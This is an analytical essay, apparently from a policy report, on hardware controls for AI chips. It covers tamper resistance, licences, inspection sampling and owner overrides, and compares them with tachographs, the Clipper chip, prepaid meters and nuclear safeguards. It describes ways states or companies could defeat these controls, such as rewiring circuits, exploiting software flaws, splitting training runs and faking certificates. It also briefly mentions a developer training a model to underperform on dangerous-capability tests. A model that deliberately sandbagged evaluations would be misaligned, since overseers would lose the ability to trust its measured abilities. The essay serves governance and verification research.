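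Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways in which rival states could come to trust the same device:

- They could design it together from scratch and make each participant justify every choice. A choice that nobody can justify by the device's purpose would arouse suspicion.
- Each bloc could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their results differed.
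- They could put one bloc's casing inside the other's.
- Each bloc could make the casings for the other's chips, and so have every reason to make them strong.

The paired processors guard against a false approval, since one bloc's processor cannot give permission alone. They are weaker against sabotage, because the chip stops if their outputs differ. A bloc could halt its rival's data centres by building a processor that starts giving different outputs on a chosen date. Swapped casings carry the same risk if they can destroy what is inside them. Aarne and Petrie reject the swap for the guarantee processor, where a deliberate flaw in the licence check could restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways.

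The factory needs guarding as well. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives of each major bloc on site, sending finished processors to testing laboratories at random, and examining a small sample down to the circuits. They would also assign devices to customers at random, so that a state could not arrange to buy a batch it had corrupted.

They want all these procedures published. Secrecy might keep out a criminal, but the main attackers here are the participating states, which would know the procedures anyway.

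### How much resistance is enough

Ansari, a computer engineer, argues that whether a chip control is tamper-proof depends on the attacker. His taxonomy of 20 mechanisms sorts attackers into tiers.

| Attacker | Likely methods | What the control has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding costs or reports | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in the licence check | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
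| Well-funded groups in countries that tolerate them | Reading keys from a chip's power use or radio emissions, disturbing its voltage | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| States with chip laboratories | Cutting and rewiring circuits, or planting a weakness during design or manufacture | Leave evidence that others can find |

Ansari models his approach to states on the IAEA. A government that attacks its own chips may succeed with some of them, but inspections, cross-sections of sample chips or discrepancies in a chip register should expose the attack. He thinks altering thousands of chips one by one would cost a state too much to be plausible. He worries more about sabotage during design or manufacture, since one hidden flaw would appear in an entire production run.

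His middle tier raises a problem for Petrie's off-switch. Ansari thinks the off-switch's tiny security blocks leave little room for defences against power measurement and voltage attacks, which have required extra circuits in smartcards and payment terminals. A casing around the whole chip can hold stronger defences because the designer has to protect only one boundary, but one breach exposes everything inside.

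Ansari's tiers are judgements, because nobody has built a governance device of this kind and had a state laboratory attack it. Petrie and Aarne say that a state could probably defeat the best casings available today, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

### A state that no longer hides

Evidence of tampering deters a government only while that government wants others to believe it is complying. In December 2002 North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and obstructed its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, then expelled the inspectors. The next month it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The seals had worked as intended, since every interested government knew at once what had happened, but North Korea went on to test its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

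Other governments had nearly four years to stop North Korea from building a nuclear weapon, and failed. With AI they might have weeks. The plutonium at Yongbyon still had to be reprocessed and a weapon designed, but a data centre full of advanced chips is ready for use. Meta's training run for Llama 3 took 54 days. An annual inspection would be far too slow, and even a device that reported a broken casing within the hour would leave little time for diplomacy.

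Petrie and Aarne defend imperfect verification with the example of the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations harder through impromptu inspections. The example is poor because the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme for years after joining. Petrie and Aarne's broader case rests on the stated assumption that the threat of retaliation is enough to deter any attack that other countries can detect. But a government that has decided to leave a treaty will usually have taken retaliation into account.

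A control that stops the chip would still matter after an open break, because other countries could refuse to renew the licences and the state would have to remove the controls to keep using its chips. Working openly, it could set up a kind of production line. With 100 machines for altering circuits and one day per chip, it would unlock 10,000 chips in 100 days. At ten days per chip, the same work would take nearly three years, by which time most of the chips would be out of date. Ansari believes such attacks do not scale, which in effect assumes the longer time. Petrie and Aarne think a state might develop a systematic process, depending on how long each chip takes, what equipment is available and how often the operation ruins the chip. There are no public estimates of these quantities for AI chips yet.

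Ansari counts hardware off-switches, as well as evidence, among the core mechanisms for a treaty, but he doubts that governments would accept them. The IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Many states would refuse to let a foreign authority stop their data centres, so Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative. Sharing the power among several governments might make it more acceptable, but he notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

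A state with its own advanced factories could leave such a treaty by making new chips without the controls, so it would not need to break into existing ones. Ansari estimates that the most demanding mechanisms take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy. He expects chip manufacturing to remain concentrated enough to impose them until about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one.

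## Can a device that binds its owner also serve the owner?

Ansari doubts that states would let a foreign authority stop their data centres, but some owners may want a device they cannot control. A company that has kept its promises about a model may be unable to prove it, and a certificate from a device the company could have altered is no more credible than the company's own statement. If such owners are common, protecting an owner and constraining one are less distinct than the examples of encryptors and tachographs suggest.

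### The value of a promise the owner cannot break

The argument runs as follows:

1. An owner wants something from an outsider, such as a contract, a permit or a rival's restraint. The outsider will agree only if the owner uses its chips in a certain way.
2. The outsider cannot see what the chips are doing, perhaps because the owner wants to keep its model secret.
3. The owner might gain by breaking its promise, and the outsider knows this. The outsider therefore trusts neither the owner's word nor a device the owner can alter.
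4. The outsider does trust a device that the owner cannot alter.
5. The owner therefore does better with a device it cannot alter.

Suppose a hospital group would pay an AI company $10 million to process patient records, provided the company does not train models on them. Secret training would be worth another $2 million to the company. The hospitals expect the company to train on the records anyway, so they refuse to sign and the company earns nothing. If a device prevents the training, the hospitals sign and the company earns $10 million.

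The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that outsiders won't trust the owner without the device. Hospitals already send records to cloud companies under ordinary contracts, because a company that broke its contract could face a lawsuit and lose other customers. The device is most useful where courts and reputation have little force, such as between rival governments.

The owner's interests can also change after it signs. If the records later become worth $30 million as training data, the company will want the device to fail. An owner who plans to cheat from the start wants a device with a good reputation and a secret flaw. So even if owners buy such devices willingly, designers have to make them strong enough to resist a hostile owner, and the outsider has to examine them.

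### Proving a claim without showing the model

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the overview volume of the flexHEG reports, that the guarantee processors combine signed receipts for their chips' operations into one statement, such as "fewer than 10²⁶ operations". The regulator would not learn the exact number.

The device could also run a safety test. The evaluator sends in encrypted questions, the developer sends in the encrypted model, and the device releases only the score. This prevents the evaluator from copying the model and the developer from training it on the questions. Researchers have built a prototype using existing confidential computing.

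Proving that something did not happen takes more work, because the developer has to account for all of its chips' time. Ten thousand H100s can perform about 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the receipts show 4 × 10²⁵ operations of permitted work, and the devices confirm idle time equivalent to another 0.8 × 10²⁵, the developer still has to account for 0.3 × 10²⁵. The regulator also has to be sure that the developer has no other chips.

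The device cannot certify that a model is "safe" unless somebody defines safety precisely enough to compute. A developer might also train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues think flexHEG could plausibly help verify that no such training took place, but that this would be very hard to do while keeping the model private.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compares the idea to the odometer in a used car. A seller who can prove low mileage gets a better price. The comparison also suggests how a voluntary device could become hard to refuse. Once most sellers show their mileage, buyers will suspect a car without a working odometer, and a developer that declines to certify its training may face the same suspicion.

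IFP expects that owners will not build the technology on their own, or not soon enough, even if they have much to gain from being believed. It argues that private companies tend to underinvest in public goods such as safety, and recommends a three-year research programme of around $30 million. Owners may also be holding back because few customers yet demand this kind of proof.

### Rivals who bind themselves

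Governments have more trouble believing one another, so they may have more to gain from devices that bind their owners. Petrie and colleagues suggest "binding commitments", in which an owner puts its chips under a rule for a fixed period and cannot lift the rule early. Other parties can check that the rule is in place. If the owner renews the rule well before it expires each time, the others will have warning if it stops renewing.

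Neither state will want to bind its chips first. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the states take turns, binding part of their stock each time. If each has 100,000 chips and binds 10,000 per turn, the state that goes first risks a disadvantage of only 10,000 chips.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two rivals would keep an agreement to limit AI development. They conclude that it could hold if leaders value winning an AI race no more than about 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power, the first side to break out of the agreement has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning, and the race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe that harms both.

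Whether breaking out of the agreement is worthwhile depends heavily on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be. In a rough calculation, the present balance scores 1, victory 1.5 and defeat 0. Breaking out carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and otherwise a 75 per cent chance of victory. If a catastrophe is no worse than defeat, breaking out is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, slightly more than staying in. If a catastrophe scores −1, the value drops to 0.91 and staying in is better. But if the first to break out has a 90 per cent chance of winning, breaking out is worth about 1.1 even with catastrophe at −1. The agreement therefore needs quick detection as well as leaders who fear catastrophe.

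Binding can also hurt the side that complies. If one state secretly learns to unlock its chips while enforced rules still restrict the other's, the honest state needs time to free its own chips, and the cheating state gets further ahead. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement with verification alone would probably be more stable, since a state that discovered cheating could respond at once.

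### What hauliers gained from tachographs

Some evidence from the haulage industry suggests that owners can value a device that regulators force on them. By 1998, according to Anderson, fleet operators or their contractors were scanning almost a third of tachograph charts into fleet management systems. They used the charts to stop drivers stealing fuel, which could cost up to 5,000 ECU per vehicle a year.

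In this use, however, the tachograph constrained the driver. The company needed a record that its drivers could not falsify, and it did not matter whether the company could. A haulier could want accurate distances for fuel and false hours for inspectors, and Anderson attributes most tachograph fraud to economic pressure on operators. The scanning shows that owners will pay for useful records, but not that they want to be bound.

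Operators could still have helped the inspectors by scanning their charts. Anderson thought that without this help, the EU's target of inspecting 1 per cent of charts was about as much as the paper system could deliver. A chip's log might likewise show a cloud company that an employee had copied a model or was using its chips for a private project. The company would then have a reason to keep the log running, but no reason to make it accurate about the company's own forbidden work.

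### An encryptor with a key for the government

The Clipper chip, which the U.S. government announced in April 1993, both protected and constrained its users. It encrypted telephone calls against eavesdroppers, but the government kept a copy of every chip's key so that law enforcement agencies could decrypt wiretapped calls.

In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recounts the Clipper affair from his time as a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly drew up plans for the Clipper chip, and the government persuaded AT&T to use it by agreeing to buy a significant number of the devices. AT&T recalled the original version. The government could also put pressure on other manufacturers, because it would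 let them export products with Clipper but not products with strong encryption that it could not read.

At the start of a call, each chip sent a block of data containing the call's key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Two government agencies each held a share of that chip's key, and investigators needed both shares to decrypt the block. To make sure that callers sent the block, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid one.

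In 1994 Blaze found that Clipper's validity check was so weak that somebody could build a device that worked with genuine Clipper devices and used the same strong encryption, but sent a block that was useless to investigators. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* answered that the method did not expose anyone's conversations to eavesdroppers, and that it took 28 minutes, too long for setting up a telephone call. NIST added that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps would probably choose something simpler, such as a device without Clipper. That is a reasonable defence of the chip's engineering, but in making it NIST conceded that a voluntary control would miss many of the people it was meant to catch.

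Blaze's *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* reports that the government was the only major customer, and that most of the devices it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years. Each cost more than $1,000, so the price may have deterred buyers as much as the government's key did. Because AT&T had withdrawn the original version, nobody can compare the two versions' sales.

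The credible-promise argument explains the failure fairly well. A caller gains nothing by proving to the police that they could listen in, while the AI company in the hospital example gains a contract. If a chip control helped only the government imposing it, buyers would have the same reason to buy other chips.

### The owner override

The problem arose more directly in the early 2000s, when a group of companies including Microsoft, Intel and IBM wanted to put a security chip in ordinary personal computers. Through attestation, the chip could report to a remote website which software the computer was running. Supporters expected this to help against viruses, but critics feared that film sellers and software companies would use it to turn away anyone who ran programs they disliked.

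In 2003 Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, proposed an "owner override", which would let an owner sitting at the computer tell the chip to sign a statement describing different software from what was actually running. An intruder on the internet could not do this, so the owner could still use attestation to discover a virus. But if a bank's website accepted only one company's browser, a customer could use another and have the chip report the approved one.

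Suppose an AI developer's chips have the same feature, and a regulator receives a signed certificate stating that a training run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The developer may have kept to the limit, or it may have performed ten times as many operations and used the override. The certificate would look the same either way, so the regulator again has to rely on the developer's word. The hospital group would be no better off.

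A chip could mark every certificate that involved an override. The regulator could then trust unmarked certificates, but the bank could reject marked ones, and its customers would lose the protection Schoen wanted for them. The computer industry did not adopt his proposal.

Schoen worried about people who have little choice. A large AI developer may negotiate what it promises to a customer and for how long. Someone who wants to watch a film, or a small laboratory that can get chips from only one supplier, may have to accept whatever terms come with the product. The device is the same in both cases, but only the developer is making a promise voluntarily.

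### Backdoors and off switches

An owner may also fear that the device will secretly serve somebody else. When Nvidia developed software for estimating where its chips are, China's top cybersecurity regulator asked whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems. According to TRT World, Nvidia firmly denied that they could. The denial may well be true, but a buyer who cannot inspect Nvidia's designs cannot check it.

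Vipra argues in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024) that the United States could keep backdoors known only to itself, or make chips for its own use that nobody could monitor. In her view, governments have to trust one another before they can reach an agreement, so a device that one government imposes will not create that trust. She also expects controls to encourage China and other countries to build their own chips.

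She also warns of "function creep", the spread of a technology beyond its original purpose. Her example is facial recognition, which police may introduce to find missing children and later use for mass surveillance. The tachograph supports her warning, since by 1998 police were also using its charts to investigate drug smuggling and illegal dumping of toxic waste. Many people would approve of those uses, but hauliers had not agreed to them when they accepted the device.

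A device could in principle limit the people who make its rules. In David Dalrymple's original flexHEG concept, the rules would restrict later rules so that nobody could ever order a chip to report on its owner. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, claimed that this approach would remove the need for chip registers, location tracking and human inspections.

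By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues had concluded that early versions would need occasional inspections, and therefore a register of the chips' owners and locations. They also thought that restricting future rules was probably infeasible at first, because the device would have to recognise a backdoor in any possible rule, using firmware that nobody could correct later. The rule-makers might also decline to bind themselves. An owner can therefore use such a device to make a binding promise more easily than the rule-makers can.

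Even a control with no hidden functions can be dangerous. In *Who Controls the Off Switch?* (2010), Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria discussed smart electricity meters that let a utility disconnect homes remotely, for instance when customers do not pay. They warned that the switches would also give a hostile government an attractive way to attack a country in war, by cutting off its households.

Operating licences for AI chips would create a similar target, and an attacker would not need to send a command. Suppose a country has a million chips with 30-day licences that expire evenly through the month. If an attack disabled the licensing office, about 33,000 chips would stop every day, and the country would lose a third of its computing power in ten days.

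Anderson and Fuloria suggested several precautions for the meters, including shared control, limits on how many homes anyone could disconnect at once, and a local override. Staggered licences similarly limit how many chips anyone can disable at once. A local override on a meter would cost an electricity company some unpaid bills, but on a chip it would give the owner the same power that Schoen's proposal would have given a computer's owner.

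### What the proposed safeguards leave open

IFP argues that an open design lets independent researchers look for hidden weaknesses, and that people come to trust what they have been able to test. Publishing the design would answer part of the Chinese regulator's question, since Chinese engineers could examine the guarantee processor. But they still would not know whether the factory had followed the design, or what the manufacturer had put in the secret circuits of the AI chip beside it. Publication also would not protect against an off switch that everyone knows about.

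Shared approval is meant to deal with known powers. But in one configuration that Aarne and Petrie describe, every major state or bloc has to sign each change, so any of them could paralyse everyone's chips by refusing to sign new rules before the old ones expire. They suggest letting some of the signatories extend the old rules. With three signatories, there is a drawback however many of them must agree to an extension.

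| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Danger |
|---|---|
| One | A state agrees to stricter rules, then secretly extends the old ones for its own chips |
| Two | Two states refuse to extend and make demands of the third |
| Three | Any one state can hold the other two hostage |

A state that had secretly unlocked its own chips would be the most dangerous, because it could refuse to sign without suffering the consequences. Shared approval also does not help owners when one government imposes a control alone. A cloud company in Malaysia would have no vote on a mechanism that the U.S. Congress required.

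Aarne and Petrie propose randomly checking about one in every thousand finished devices. The chance of catching sabotage depends on how many devices the saboteur has altered.

| Altered devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an altered device when they see one. If they did so only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices would fall from 63 to 39 per cent.

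Scanning a sample of the devices reassures an owner who fears that a foreign power could shut down a whole data centre, because the saboteur would have to alter thousands of them. It offers much less to a developer whose model a thief could steal through a single altered chip. If the weakness is in the approved design, every device will match the drawings and the scans won't reveal it.

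## Which precedents fit AI chip controls best?

A thief who wants a company's model may need to alter only one chip, while a company hiding a large training run may need to alter thousands. The same was true of older devices. A film pirate needed only one player, but a haulier who wanted to falsify the hours for fifty trucks had to alter fifty sets of records. The table compares the main precedents on this point and five others. Its last row describes a chip of the kind Petrie proposes, which contains no secret that unlocks other chips and stops working unless somebody renews its licence.

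| Device | What one break yields | Devices a cheat needs | The cheat's means | Can inspectors reach it? | Must it reconnect? | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film disc and player | A copy that plays anywhere | One | Hobbyists, small software firms | No | No | No, though many countries ban copying tools |
| Graphics card with Nvidia's mining limit | A program that frees most cards | All the miner's cards, by free download | Mining firms | No | No | No |
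| Pay television card | A master key for any number of forged cards | One | Pirates who can pay a laboratory | No | Yes, to the broadcast | No |
| Prepaid electricity meter | Free power at one address | One per household | Households, thieves, dishonest utility staff | Yes, though visits can be dangerous | No, but it needs new tokens | Usually a condition of supply |
| Tachograph | A false record for one truck | One per truck | Hauliers, bribed workshops | Yes, at the roadside and the depot | No, but drivers must produce the records | Yes |
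| Nuclear inspectors' seal | Access to one container | Perhaps one | A state | Yes, if the state admits them | No | Yes, under treaty |
| AI chip with an operating licence | The use of one chip | From a handful to 100,000 or more | Companies, criminals, states | Yes, in declared data centres, if the owner or the state admits them | Yes, for each renewal | Not yet |

The chip is closest to the electricity meter in what someone gains from breaking one device, so the darknet argument does not apply to it. An owner can rent out an unlocked chip over a network, but each hour of computing goes to only one customer.

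An attacker trying to defeat an AI chip's controls may have the resources of a state that breaks a nuclear safeguards seal. Households had no laboratories for rewiring their prepaid meters, so the record of those meters is not evidence of how well a chip would withstand a laboratory attack.

Nuclear inspectors have a harder task than chip inspectors in one respect. One cask of spent fuel can hold enough plutonium for several bombs, so they must seal every cask. An inspector looking for a large hidden training run can check a sample of the chips, because one altered chip would be of little use to a cheater.

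The law could change soon if Congress passes the defence bill, which is to include the Chip Security Act, according to Eastland. But the act would require a way to locate exported chips, not a licence to operate them.

### What it costs to alter many chips

A simple formula separates attacks that resemble film piracy from those that resemble meter fraud:

total cost = fixed cost + cost per device × number of devices

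The fixed cost of altering chips covers equipment, staff and the chips that the attacker ruins while learning the method. Suppose this is $5 million, and each further chip costs $10,000 in labour and machine time. Altering 10,000 chips then costs $5 million + $10,000 × 10,000 = $105 million. If the attacker instead finds a flaw that a program can exploit, the cost per chip is close to zero, and the total stays near $5 million for ten chips or a million. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has published the cost of either attack on a chip control.

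The number of devices an owner would have to alter depends on what the owner wants to do. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. According to Petrie and Aarne, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a reduced version of the H100. Both runs date from 2024, and O'Gara and colleagues already gave more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what leading developers use. At the assumed prices, altering 100,000 chips would cost about $1 billion.

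Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would just fit on nine chips, though in practice an owner would probably use two servers with eight chips each. Altering 16 chips costs $5.16 million, nearly all of it the fixed cost. A company with millions of customers needs many such 16-chip groups, but a government that wants one copy of the model for its own analysts may need only one.

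Petrie wants the off-switch to stop a clandestine project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 chips. Unlocking each chip would have to cost ($1 billion − $5 million) ÷ 10,000 = $99,500 to use up that budget, about ten times the assumed figure. The design is meant to raise the cost by forcing an attacker to make thousands of precise edits on every chip. Petrie adds that the features on the most advanced chips are smaller than most common editing tools can resolve.

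An attacker who ruins one chip in four loses one for every three edited successfully. If a chip costs $30,000, that adds $10,000 to each success and doubles the assumed cost per device. But designers gain nothing by raising the cost above what a smuggler charges for a chip without any control, because the attacker will then buy that chip.

### How many chips an inspector has to check

Suppose an owner has altered a fraction f of its chips. An inspector who picks one at random gets an unaltered chip with probability 1 − f, and does so n times in a row with probability of about (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is therefore about

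1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10 per cent of the chips have been altered, an inspector who checks 30 at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If 0.1 per cent have been altered, the chance is only about 3 per cent, and the inspector would have to check roughly 3,000 chips to reach 95 per cent. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it.

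The next table applies both formulas to an owner with 100,000 chips. All its costs and probabilities are illustrative.

| Altered chips | What they might be enough for | Cost to the owner | Chance of detection, 30 inspected | Chance of detection, 3,000 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Running one copy of a model the size of V3 | $5.2 million | 0.5% | 38% |
| 100 | Perhaps a hidden link between two clusters | $6 million | 3% | 95% |
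| 2,048 | Training V3 | $25.5 million | 46% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | The clandestine project that Petrie wants to stop | $105 million | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 16,000 | Training Llama 3 | $165 million | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

An owner who altered 2,048 chips for a 56-day run would probably face two monthly inspections. If inspectors checked 30 chips each time, the chance of detection would rise from 46 per cent after one inspection to 71 per cent after two.

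The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they see. If they recognised only half, the 96 per cent would fall to 79. It also assumes that the owner cannot swap a clean chip into the sample. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) therefore proposes that inspectors request specific chips by unique identifier, often at short notice, and that the data centre then give access to them.

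*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023; Chinchilla is a language model) applies the same reasoning to past computing. At random moments, on average every ten days, each chip would store a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. Inspectors would compare the fingerprints on sampled chips with the owner's training records, check the chips' serial numbers, and look for damage to the recording mechanism. A chip used in the run is useful evidence only if it stored a fingerprint during the period under inspection. About 95 per cent of the chips would do so in a month.

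One of Shavit's examples is a training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, which would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year. If the owner has 100,000 H100s, that is 4 per cent of them, or 3.8 per cent after allowing for missing fingerprints. Checking 60 chips over the year gives a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one used in the run (1 − 0.962⁶⁰ ≈ 0.9). To catch a run the size of GPT-3's, which used 3.14 × 10²³ operations, inspectors would have to check more than 24,000 of the 100,000 chips.

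Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021, could watch for training runs of about 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips worldwide. The estimate assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, which is more plausible if owners ship the chips to a central site than if inspectors travel to each data centre. Fixed limits would also need more inspectors over time, because faster chips and better training methods reduce the number of chips needed for a model of a given ability, and fewer chips are harder to find among a growing stock. The largest runs should stay easier to detect because they use a large share of the stock.

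Companies could spoil the calculation by colluding. If ten of them each contributed 1 per cent of their chips to a joint run, an inspector who audited only one company would be looking for just 1 per cent of its chips. Shavit proposes treating all owners' chips as one large fleet, which requires an inspectorate with access to every owner. Chips that do other work, such as climate modelling, leave a bigger gap. Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish such work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt from recording, and a dishonest owner would want its training chips exempted too.

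### Where the likeness to meters holds and where it fails

The comparison fits best when a forbidden project needs thousands of chips and the owner must unlock each one separately. Each additional chip then raises the owner's costs and risk of detection, as each additional truck does for a haulier who cheats.

It is weaker if the control only limits how many chips can work together, since a few altered devices can link two permitted clusters. Better methods of training over slow connections may make even a good limit less useful. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, small by current standards, on computers spread across continents. In one such project the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. O'Gara and colleagues expect this trend to affect cluster limits most and licences less, because a chip needs its licence wherever it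 is used.

A single leak is enough to do the damage for some secrets, such as the master key in a pay television card. A thief who breaks one chip may get a whole model, and anyone with a copy of the regulator's signing key could open every chip. But a copied identity key can be used to fake the location or certificates of only the chip it came from. Although designers have some choice over which kind of secret a chip contains, a model will still be valuable to whoever gets the first copy.

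Software flaws are worse for the inspector than stolen keys, because an owner can exploit them without touching the casing. An inspector could open all 100,000 chips and find them all intact, so f is zero in the sampling formula. Ansari expects companies to attack mostly this way. The company is the adversary most like a haulier, so that adversary would probably prefer an attack that costs the same for any number of chips.

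Inspecting the factory would not solve this problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors evaluate chip designs and test a few randomly chosen finished chips against them. This could expose a factory that departed from the design. It would help with a flaw in the design itself only if the evaluators noticed it, and the owner's engineers can keep looking for years afterwards. Expiring licences can at least limit how long a known flaw stays useful. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists forcing owners to update their chips as one purpose of licensing.

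A state that openly defies the controls also no longer cares what inspectors find, so only the money and time needed to alter the chips can deter it. At $30,000 each, 10,000 chips cost $300 million, so paying another $105 million to unlock them would be unpleasant but probably worthwhile. The time may restrain a state more than the money does. Hauliers could not openly defy the tachograph rules, because police could still stop a truck without a tachograph on the road.

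### A precedent for each purpose

The smart tachograph, which records a truck's positions, is the best precedent for checking where chips are. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A single visit would have found the chips in place, but regular location signals would have shown that they had later moved, or at least that they had stopped reporting.

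Users can also cheat both systems with a borrowed identity. Truck drivers use a friend's card, and a chip owner could load a chip's key into a device that stays behind in the approved country. The owner would have to do this for each chip, so the cost would rise with the size of the shipment.

The truck precedent fits chips imperfectly, mainly because police can still reach a truck, while a smuggled chip is beyond the reach of the authorities that restricted it. A location check mostly helps those authorities decide which buyers to refuse next time. Without it, they have to use blunter measures. On 17 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced limits on exports of advanced chips to several Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, according to the Reuters overview in The Standard.

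The tachograph is also a precedent for metering that counts operations without stopping the chip, because both produce evidence for a later inspection. In the British conviction survey, most offenders had left the instrument alone and manipulated what surrounded it. A chip owner could similarly divide a training run into parts that each look permissible. Ansari cites a calculation by RAND, an American research organisation, that the 5.8 × 10²³ operations used to train the language model BLOOM could have appeared as 58 separate runs of 10²². Each count would be accurate, so an inspector would have to establish that the runs belonged together, as inspectors did with the drivers who exchanged trucks at Penrith.

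Limits on driving hours are an imperfect precedent for limits on training operations. Nine hours at the wheel tire a driver about as much now as they did in 1998, but developers can train a better model each year with the same number of operations. They can also use a large model to teach a smaller one, whose own training stays below the limit. Whoever sets a limit on operations therefore has to keep revising it, even if every meter works perfectly.

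The prepaid electricity meter is the obvious precedent for licensing AI chips, because it also stops when the customer's permission runs out. Computing already has something similar in Intel On Demand, which lets customers unlock extra functions on Intel server processors by buying a licence. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which an AI chip without a valid licence would drop to 1 per cent of its performance.

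An electricity utility supplies both the power and the permission to use it, so if a household defeats its meter, the utility can still disconnect the cable in the street. A chip regulator supplies only permission, because the owner already has the chip and gets power from someone else. Once the owner has defeated the licence check, the regulator has nothing else to cut off unless it can persuade the power company to act.

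Nuclear safeguards are a good precedent for verifying AI treaties because in both cases the state being inspected might cheat, inspectors enter with its consent, and they aim to produce evidence in time for other governments to act. As with nuclear material, the inspectors might prefer to rely on their own equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes separate devices that would avoid the weaknesses of security features inside the chips. Physically secured computers would repeat samples of the declared work to check the declarations. Power meters and other sensors would show whether the declared work accounted for everything the data centre had done. Nuclear inspectors similarly compare a plant's accounts with their own measurements.

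Nuclear safeguards are an imperfect precedent for AI chip controls because inspectors have to verify different things. A state complies with nuclear safeguards if its declared material is still there, and a sealed cask that nobody has opened is enough to show that. An AI treaty would restrict what a state does with chips that keep running. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers what states might do if they did not trust the monitoring. They could let one another see all the work their chips are doing or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Switched-off chips would be almost as easy to check as sealed casks, but their owners would lose all the income from running models on them.

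The ordinary military encryptor remains the best guide for only one purpose, protecting model weights. The owner wants the device to work, will report a suspected theft and has good reason to install updates. The table of altered chips is of little use here, because a thief may need only one altered chip and has no large fleet to hide. The size of the models helps the owner somewhat. Sending the 671 gigabytes of V3 at 100 megabits per second would take about 15 hours, which gives a watchful owner a chance to notice.

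After a theft, however, the weights are more like a film. The US Navy could change its keys after the capture of the Pueblo to protect every later message. A developer that discovers a theft can secure its next model but cannot change the stolen copy, which will run on any sufficiently large group of chips, including chips without a control.
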